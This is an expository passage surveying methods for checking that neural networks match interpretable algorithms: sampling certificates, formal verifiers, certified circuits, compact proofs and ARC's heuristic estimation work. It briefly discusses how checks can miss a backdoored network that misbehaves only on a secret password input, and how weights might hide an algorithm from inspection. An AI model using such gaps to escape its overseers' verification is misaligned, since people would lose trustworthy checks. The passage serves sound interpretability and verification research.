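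The method also lets researchers search for failures during the test. They can draw, say, 30% of the interventions from a distribution that concentrates on suspected weaknesses, as long as they weight the results. An intervention that is drawn three times as often as it would be under Π counts one third as much, so the estimate still applies to Π.

In Asiaee's comparisons, a search that learned from past failures needed more samples than ordinary sampling. To show that one description's fidelity was below 0.70, the search needed a median of 118 samples, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To certify another description at 0.90, it needed 3,800 instead of 1,217. These comparisons measured only how quickly each method settled a claim about the average, so a search could still be useful for collecting examples of failures to study.

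Asiaee states that narrow intervals don't make the underlying claim correct. They show how precisely a score has been estimated, but the score may still be a poor measure of whether the description captures the network's causal structure. For instance, the false carry in Llama would probably receive an excellent certificate.

### How many samples a claim needs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what it takes to check claims such as "at most three attention heads carry the answer". It counts a set of heads as sufficient if replacing their outputs with those from a second prompt makes the model prefer the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

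Researchers usually try many sets on the same batch of prompts and report one that exceeds the threshold, but with so many candidates, some set may exceed it by luck. In tests on six small language models, He and colleagues used claims that were false by half a percentage point. Such a claim passed 38% of the time when the result was read directly off 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. None passed in 3,600 attempts under their own procedure, which accounts for the number of candidates.

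They then tested 223 claims about seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions needed depends mainly on how close the true success rate is to the threshold. Showing that a rate exceeds 90% takes roughly 100 times as many interventions when the true rate is 90.1% as when it is 91%. Showing that some small set of heads is sufficient also takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set would be. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

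Some of these results were precise enough to reveal differences between models. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The middle-sized model needed exactly two heads for this, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three.

Showing that failures are rare needs far more samples. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n samples without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

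| Samples without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 37,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

At 1,000 runs per second, three billion samples take about 35 days. That is possible for a small network but very expensive for a large language model. A single failure among those samples would raise the bound by nearly 60%. With fewer samples, a bound that small has to come from something other than counting failures, such as a proof or an estimate based on the network's structure.

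### When the inputs change

All these guarantees hold only for the distribution the samples came from. Palumbo and colleagues' results cover random formulas with ten clauses, and Asiaee's results for GPT-2 cover one kind of sentence, so neither establishes how the same networks behave on other inputs.

If the input distribution changes but no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of c. For example, a bound of 0.1% becomes 1% when c is 10. If the new distribution includes inputs that could never have appeared in the sample, no such c exists and the old bound doesn't cover those inputs.

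A guarantee against an adversary has to cover every input the adversary could choose, because repeating a single input on which the match fails makes the failure rate 100%. Even a very low failure rate on random samples can leave an enormous number of such inputs. For the 2-SAT network, there are 100 ways to write a clause with two of the ten possible literals (a variable or its negation), so there are up to 10²⁰ formulas with ten clauses. If they were all equally likely, the bound of 0.0037% for the parsing step would still allow the match to fail on nearly four quadrillion of them. Random sampling is also very unlikely to expose a network that behaves normally except when the input contains a particular long password.

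## Proving a match over whole regions of inputs

A neural network verifier can prove that the match holds for every input in a region, even though the region contains infinitely many. Sampling cannot do this, because the match may still fail on an input that researchers did not sample.

### How a verifier works

A verification query consists of a network f, a set P of allowed inputs and a set Q of forbidden outputs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, define the task as deciding whether some x satisfies

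x ∈ P and f(x) ∈ Q.

Any such x is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If none exists, the network never produces a forbidden output on P. P is usually a box, meaning each input number has a lower and an upper limit.

The parity network's update, |h − x|, gives a small example. Set x to 0.5, let h range from 0 to 1, and forbid outputs above 0.6. The network computes

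ReLU(h − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − h),

which never exceeds 0.5 on this range, so the verifier should find no counterexample.

We can prove this by splitting into cases. Once we fix which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero, the network is a linear function. The output is h − 0.5 when h is at least 0.5, and 0.5 − h when h is at most 0.5. Neither can exceed 0.5, which completes the proof. This method is exact, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases.

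Bound propagation is faster. It computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Here h − 0.5 and 0.5 − h both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 0.5, and the computed range for their sum is 0 to 1. This range is sound, meaning it contains every possible output, but it is too wide to exclude 0.6 because the calculation does not account for the two ReLUs never being positive together.

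Modern verifiers combine the two methods. They compute bounds first, and if these are inconclusive, they split the box or a ReLU in two and compute new bounds for each part. In the example, one split at h = 0.5 is enough. The best verifiers also use bounds that are linear functions of the input instead of constants, which preserves some of the relationship between neurons. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

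### Two systems in one query

To prove that a network N and an algorithm A agree within δ on a region P of inputs, we can join them into one system that gives both the same input x, as Xiang and Shao did with two networks, and outputs N(x) − A(x). A counterexample is an input in P for which this output is above δ or below −δ. If the verifier proves that P contains none, then N and A differ by at most δ on every input in P.

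The step condition fits the same pattern, with a vector of activations c as the shared input. One branch applies the network's layer N and then the abstraction map α, and the other applies α and then the algorithm's step A. The verifier checks whether α(N(c)) and A(α(c)) can differ by more than δ. It must be able to encode both α and A, which is easy for sums and maxima. The region P must also contain every activation vector that can occur at that layer, so the proof still needs an invariant.

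Linear bounds are especially useful for joint queries. Suppose N and A both return their input x, which lies between 0 and 1. Separate ranges for the two outputs show only that their difference is between −1 and 1. Bounds written in terms of x show that the difference is x − x = 0.

One benchmark in the competition tests whether the output of a neural network controller for a taxiing aircraft stays within a given margin of a human-readable formula, a linear function of the network's inputs. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings in the simulated camera image. The query language could not express this relation between inputs and outputs, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. A new version of the language, released in 2026, allows queries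 about several networks at once.

### Circuits with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use joint queries to find circuits that provably match the whole network. Each circuit consists of neurons or image filters. They patch the components outside the circuit, which means replacing their activations.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a region, with the removed components fixed at constant values such as zero. The region consists of small boxes around a few data points. The search for such a circuit starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches.

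Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks the match only on the data points themselves, which were three images per circuit. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits were robust:

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Robust, sampled | Robust, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
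| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction, because the search removes a component only with a proof. The low figures for the sampled circuits are more informative. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 was enough to break most of the digit circuits, although they had matched the network on the original images. But three images are a very small sample, and a search that also tested random or adversarially chosen changes to each image would probably have done better in well under 612 seconds.

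The guarantee also depends on what has to match. For digits and photographs, the main experiment required only the correct class's score to stay within 2.0 of the full network's, so the circuit could still give a different class the highest score. On the digit network, stronger guarantees left little room for simplification. When all ten digit scores had to stay within 4.0, the certified circuits kept 28.1 of the 34 neurons on average. Under the original criterion, widening the boxes from 0.01 to 0.05 left 28.8 neurons.

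### Patching with every value in a region

Constant patches are somewhat arbitrary, because a removed neuron may never be zero in ordinary use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input, while the removed components take the values they have on some other input z. For every z in a region, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output on the fixed input. This is an interchange test with infinitely many source inputs. They encode it by running the full network on z and copying the removed components' activations into the circuit.

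Circuits found with zero patching met this requirement in 58.0% of the digit cases and 46.4% of the photograph cases. Certified circuits always met it, and on digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons instead of 20.0. The photograph circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network. The figures for the photograph network exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time while checking the circuits found with zero or mean patching.

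### When is a circuit as small as possible?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" for a circuit that matches the network:

- quasi-minimal: there is at least one component whose removal breaks the match;
- locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it;
- subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it;
- cardinally minimal: no matching circuit has fewer components.

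An example from their proofs shows that a locally minimal set of components can still include unnecessary ones. For x between 0 and 1, let a network output v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where v₁ and v₂ are both ReLU(x) and v₃ is x. The output is x. Removing any one component changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged.

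The search goes wrong because matching is not monotonic in this network, meaning that adding components to a matching circuit can break the match. Here v₃ alone matches, but adding v₂ gives x − x = 0. If matching were monotonic, a single pass through the components would always produce a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component only if removing it from the current circuit breaks the match. Under monotonicity, no smaller subset of that circuit without the component could match either, because adding the other components back would preserve the match.

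Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that have to satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, with a patching region at least as large as the input region. They also assume that if some components take their activations from one input and the rest from another, some single input produces the whole combination.

A network with several layers can hardly satisfy this assumption, because the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. We can't combine the first layer's values on one input with the second layer's values on another unless both inputs give the same second-layer values. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the trained networks in the experiments, so their circuits may be larger than necessary, though the robustness proofs still hold.

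These guarantees compare the network with one of its subgraphs, and none of them identifies an algorithm. A proof that 19 of 72 filters reproduce a score doesn't show what those filters compute. In refinement terms, the specification is a smaller network, which may be just as hard to interpret.

### Checking a transformer circuit against a program

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does compare circuits with readable programs. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quote mark that opened it, single or double. The other is to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each case, only the model's choice between the two candidate tokens counts. Somani extracts a circuit by deleting connections between the transformer's parts, then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution, to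 check four properties:

- Equivalence: the circuit makes the same choice as the program on every input in a finite list.
- Invariance: irrelevant changes to the text do not affect the choice.
- Edge necessity: for every connection in the circuit, deleting it changes the choice on at least one input.
- Robustness: the choice survives any small change to the final residual, which is the list of activations from which the model computes its token scores.

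The solver verified all four properties for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, on 128 inputs per task. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. As Somani points out, simply running all 128 inputs would have established equivalence. Of the four properties, only robustness covers a continuous region.

In another experiment, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to a circuit that was too hard to encode, then compared the network with candidate programs. One program for quotes agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which they differed. For brackets, the solver proved a program equivalent on every input up to the chosen limits.

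Some operations in ordinary transformers are hard for a solver to handle. Layer normalization, for instance, divides activations by their standard deviation, which involves a square root. Somani first replaced it with an operation made of sums, comparisons and thresholds. In a model the size of GPT-2, this replacement accounted for most of the loss in language-modelling performance. It also complicated the proofs. In one small model, half the inputs lay close to a point where the operation switches from one formula to another. The verifier could not decide whether the circuit was robust there, although no counterexample was found.

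A later version of the paper removes normalization altogether. During further training on 1.3 billion tokens, fixed constants gradually take the place of the varying standard deviations, and the constants can then be absorbed into the weights. Robustness becomes easy to calculate. If the chosen token leads the other by m, and w is the difference between the two tokens' output weights, then changing each number in the final residual by at most ε changes the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. The choice is therefore safe as long as

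ε < m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Attention was the other obstacle, because encoding its calculation directly was still intractable with 768 activations per token, as in the smallest GPT-2. Somani therefore replaced the relevant attention head with a restricted program that selects earlier tokens by explicit rules about their identity and position.

The model may need retraining after such a replacement, and in small models this sometimes made the program irrelevant or moved the mechanism to another head. In the GPT-2-sized model, Somani retrained only the new head's value and output weights. With that head switched off, the network is the same before and after retraining, so retraining cannot have created a way to bypass the program.

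The resulting quote circuit has three connections, and all four properties hold on 1,280 prompts. The check took 67 seconds and needed no search, because the program fixes what attention selects on each prompt and exact arithmetic determines the rest. Somani modified GPT-2 to make the proof possible, so the original model remains unverified. The 1,280 prompts include those used during development, so the result gives no assurance about new ones. In an earlier test on held-out prompts, a quote circuit extracted without these changes failed on one.

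### Why larger proofs are hard

Verification is NP-complete, and Elboher and colleagues note that the proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Training for verifiability helps only partly. One of the competition's organisers ran 60,000 queries on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the queries on one network.

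Bounds also become looser with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of activations by 45°, and both activations start between −1 and 1. The corners of the rotated square stick out of the original one, so the ranges grow by a factor of √2. The next layer widens them by the same factor again. After 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide, although rotation doesn't change distances. Linear bounds avoid this problem for pure rotations, but every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative still introduces some error.

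In attention, a transformer multiplies queries by keys to get scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by values, and all of these depend on the input. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes each case exactly linear, but a product of two activations stays nonlinear however finely we split their ranges. If both activations range from −1 to 1, the best linear upper and lower bounds on their product are 2 apart at the centre. Splitting both ranges in half reduces the gap to 0.5 but leaves four boxes to check. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) warns that the established bounds for these products may be too loose for real-world models.

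Better bounds exist for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that, given a range for each score, the weighted sum is largest when the items with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the items by value, the verifier only has to find the best cut-off between the two groups. No tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone, so improving on it requires information about how the scores vary together. The tests used small image models.

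A verifier may also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. A counterexample is easy to check independently, but a claim that none exists needs a certificate. Elboher and colleagues propose splitting this certificate into a proof that a smaller network is safe and a proof that the smaller network covers the original. Their smaller network returns a set of possible outputs, which must contain the original's output for every x in P. The second proof is a refinement proof with a nondeterministic specification. Elboher and colleagues have not yet evaluated the method.

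### Boxes that contain no sentences

For images, a box around a data point can reasonably be read as slight changes in brightness. Text has no equivalent because words don't vary continuously. One of the competition's benchmarks instead uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Its designers altered each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, computed an embedding for every version, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all. The task is to determine whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

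Most points in such a box probably correspond to no sentence. The box may also include sentences with a different meaning and exclude harmless paraphrases. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that computes the embeddings.

Somani avoids this problem by listing actual prompts, but the list grows quickly as a template gains free positions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a template with two free positions has about 2.5 billion versions.

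### The largest cases in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, though inclusion in a benchmark doesn't mean any tool verified it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample. The track included 400 queries about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Since the tool left only 209 queries unsolved, it must have solved at least 191 of these. The vision transformers in the benchmark had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

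These queries mostly concern robustness and similar properties of a single network. Proofs that two systems match cover smaller networks. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits for networks with fewer than 300,000 parameters. Somani verified matches between transformers and readable programs, and the largest transformer whose attention was not replaced by a program has about 8,000 parameters.

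## Using an understanding of the network to shorten the proof

A general-purpose verifier uses only a network's weights, but someone who also knows how the network computes its answers can often skip most of the cases in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this fact to grade mechanistic interpretations, by turning each one into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The shorter the proof and the closer the bound is to the true accuracy, the better the interpretation.

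### Length and tightness

Each proof consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The interpretation helps researchers design the program, but the argument doesn't depend on the interpretation being correct. If the interpretation is wrong for some network, the program will probably return a low number, but the bound still holds.

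Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and a record of the run can serve as a certificate. This record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They don't count the time spent studying the network and designing the program.

Some proofs require no understanding of the network. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview, Gross told Filan that one can also stop partway. If the network is right on half of the inputs, its accuracy is at least 50%, whatever it does on the rest. An interpretation is useful only if it gives a better bound than this partial check for the same number of operations.

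Limiting the length of the proof partly solves the problem of relations and maps that fit almost any algorithm by listing its answers. A proof that relied on such a list would have to check it, which takes about as long as running the network on every input. The limit therefore excludes such relations and maps without anyone having to decide in advance which ones to allow. The theorem itself is still only about outputs, so the evidence about the network's method is that a short proof exists.

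### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer with one attention head. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds and applied 102 proof strategies to them. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by 1. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 8,000.

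The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. A second proof, called cubic, checks simplified versions of each input instead. For the input [10, 40, 25, 7], these versions keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, but contain at most one other number, as in [10, 40, 10, 7] and [25, 40, 25, 7]. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simplified versions must also be right on the original. The number of cases therefore grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

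The remaining 100 strategies are all cheaper than the cubic proof and use the whole interpretation. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case within it. Some also replace the full table of attention scores with the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention". These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
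|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simpler algebra | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention simplified to one pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and gives up less than five percentage points. With the same number of operations, brute force would cover only about four of the 16.8 million inputs. The advantage grows with longer lists. Each additional number multiplies the computation for brute force by 64, and Gross estimates that 20 numbers would take about as much computation as training GPT-4. The computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length, so going from 4 numbers to 20 multiplies it by about 25.

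The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure used in the proof is correct. A brute-force proof uses no structure, so it needs a separate score for each of 64 possible outputs on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ parameters in total. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer free parameters. In the interview with Filan, Gross went further and said that a reasonably short proof cannot be found without understanding the network.

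There is also some evidence that tightness measures how accurate an interpretation is. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models in which the single pattern captures the attention scores better, although this explained only about 41% of the variation in tightness for the strategy with the clearest trend.

A bound can be loose because of the algebra, even when the interpretation is good. The two sub-cubic proofs, which guarantee accuracies of 70.2% and 34.9%, differ in how they bound a sum. Suppose one part of the sum is −10y and the other is 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is z, so it is never below −0.1. But if we minimize each part separately, we get −10 and −0.1, for a bound of −10.1. If we move the predictable 10y into the first part before minimizing, it cancels the −10y and the bound is −0.1. This change doubled the guaranteed accuracy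 with about the same amount of computation.

### Small errors that might all add up

According to Gross and colleagues, the shortest proofs lose so much mainly because of structureless errors, which are small leftovers that the interpretation doesn't explain and that have no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine.

Suppose a network's output differs from the algorithm's by the sum of 100 errors, each of size 0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If the signs are random and independent, the sum is typically about

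0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

Suppose also that the network gives the wrong answer only if the total exceeds 0.5. If the errors have random signs, the chance of this is less than 1 in 100,000. But a proof that uses only the size of each error can't rule it out.

For a single input, we could calculate the 100 errors and add them up. But the errors change with the input, and repeating the calculation for every input is brute force again. A shorter proof needs a reason why the errors cancel, and the only reason may be that nothing makes them all point in the same direction.

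The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and its strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which was too large for the accuracy guarantee to be useful. Bounds obtained by multiplying Lipschitz constants are too large for a similar reason.

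The interview with Filan discusses fine-tuning the network to suppress leftovers that do nothing useful. Leftovers from circuits that do other important work are harder to deal with, because removing them would damage the network. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so features stored along them interfere very little, but confirming this for a particular network means comparing every pair of directions. Gross suggests replacing such random arrangements with systematic ones that can be bounded with little computation. He considers randomness the biggest problem for scaling up these proofs but has not found a fundamental barrier.

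### Choosing between two explanations

Compact proofs can also help when explanations conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts a case described by Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024). Two research teams had studied networks that learn a group operation, such as combining two reorderings of five objects into one. Both teams' explanations seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other.

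Wilson Wu's team developed a more complete explanation and turned it into a proof. For networks that combine reorderings of five objects, the proof ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation was not accurate enough to guarantee 95%. The team could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, which is decent evidence that the new explanation captures something the earlier ones left out. The saving is tiny compared with the cubic proof's factor of four million, but brute force has only 120² = 14,400 inputs to check here, so there was much less to save.

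Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and found compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these criteria into account. Their judgement is not entirely independent, since Jaburi also contributed to a proof in the original paper.

Gross told Filan about a newer project that would produce most of the proof automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a small network trained to describe the activations of all layers at once as a combination of a few features. The proof first calculates how accurate the network would be if this description were perfect. It then bounds how far the description is from the real activations and tracks this error through the layers, much as in an approximate simulation. The proof saves work only if it also handles each feature separately and combines the results, which requires the features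 to interact only in simple ways.

### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are not a workable long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a network. Mathematicians have the same trouble proving that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it.

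ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. With no known pattern in the digits of π, the best guess is that 1/10 of them are zeros, and in the example with 100 errors, it is that the errors mostly cancel. The estimate changes if someone later finds a pattern. ARC applied this approach to the transformer that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were.

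Without a proof, we need another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where correctly calling one coin flip counts as one bit. An explanation's score is the number of coincidences in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept it, and a lower score is better.

ARC's example is a logical circuit with eight inputs that returns TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. It has two halves that read the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. Better explanations lower the total:

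| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE is worth log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and 256 of them are worth 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, but together with the last observation it shows that one half of the circuit always returns the opposite of the other. One half must therefore be TRUE, which explains every TRUE the circuit returns, so the best explanation here is also a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, the best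 explanation would probably be that the output looks random.

### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting scores an explanation but doesn't set a standard for how accurate an estimate should be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets one with a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that, given the right explanation, one can always estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as by sampling, with about the same compute and without relying on samples.

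To state it more exactly, let a network with weights θ take an input in two parts, a context c and a remainder x. We want its average output over random x for a given c. Running it on 1/ε² random values of x gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of θ has an explanation π at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every ε the estimator:

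- takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- has a squared error, averaged over random contexts, of at most ε² times the average variance;
- is mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure.

The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, π could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs we try. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because we have tested only 100 inputs. A higher estimate would require an explanation of why the network returns 1 on other inputs.

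ARC argues that this can match sampling because, if the true average differs from the default guess by more than chance allows, some structure must cause the difference, and π can describe it. Suppose the default guess is 0.5 and the true average is 0.49, perhaps because only the first 10 bits of the input matter and the network happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π can include the fact that the other bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference.

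The main reason to use an understanding of the network is to estimate the probability of rare failures, which would take an enormous number of runs to observe by sampling. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one such event would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

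### Results for random networks

By 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling for a few random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. The most developed result is for feed-forward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running the network.

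For a single ReLU whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Sampling would take about 340,000 runs to get within about 0.001 of this. In a whole network, the activations after each layer are not exactly normally distributed, so the method also tracks some higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far the distribution is from normal, along with the means and correlations. It calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before.

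Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers of width n, and for small enough errors ε, the method's running time is proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so for wide enough networks the new method is faster by a factor of about n. The theorem assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

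The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. There is a 99% chance that such an event would not occur at all in that many samples.

Deeper networks are a problem. In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve on its methods and strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, each 256 neurons wide. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant produced with help from a language model, surveys the published entries. Methods based only on cumulants were not competitive. Many of the best published entries ran the network on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and one of them reduced its error by a further 17.6% with a cumulant-based correction. The survey is unofficial, and many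 contestants, including the leader, had not published their methods.

jamesrahenry also compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at equal cost. The two were about even at the contest's width and depth. The analytic method won at every width with 12 layers, and at width 1,024 it kept its advantage up to about 48 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which should suit analytic methods better. None of this refutes the principle, which says only that a good enough estimator exists.

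### Doubts about the conjecture

Random networks are also the easy case, because they have no learned algorithm to explain. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method doesn't yet extend to trained networks. The method assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks the simplest deviations from that distribution, but training can make particular complicated deviations important. ARC hopes to track these by updating the explanation after every training step, and expects this to be much harder than the random case.

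In a personal account published by ARC, one of its researchers writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator. He would regard continued failure as a serious warning sign. He also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would not be enough, which is one reason ARC wants to watch the training process. If he is right, outsiders who receive only the weights may be unable to find the explanation.

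Another problem is that "mechanistic" has no definition, so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture in general. ARC can still test whether a particular method matches sampling.

### What an estimate leaves open

A refinement guarantee covers every input, whereas a heuristic estimate, even a very accurate one, is an average over a distribution of inputs. With the 100 errors, the heuristic estimate of the chance of a wrong answer would be below 1 in 100,000. An adversary might still find an input that makes all the errors add up instead of cancelling, and a worst-case bound would cover that input.

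The estimate can also be wrong about the average itself. The theorem about random networks bounds the squared error averaged over all choices of weights, so the error for a particular network may exceed that bound. The accuracy guaranteed by a compact proof, by contrast, can be far below the true accuracy but never above it.

Compact proofs and ARC's approach also differ in who has to be trusted. Anyone can rerun the program in a compact proof and check its argument, but ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation it receives. For instance, if training happened to select weights with an unusually high failure rate, the explanation may have to include this as a bare fact, with no evidence that others could check.

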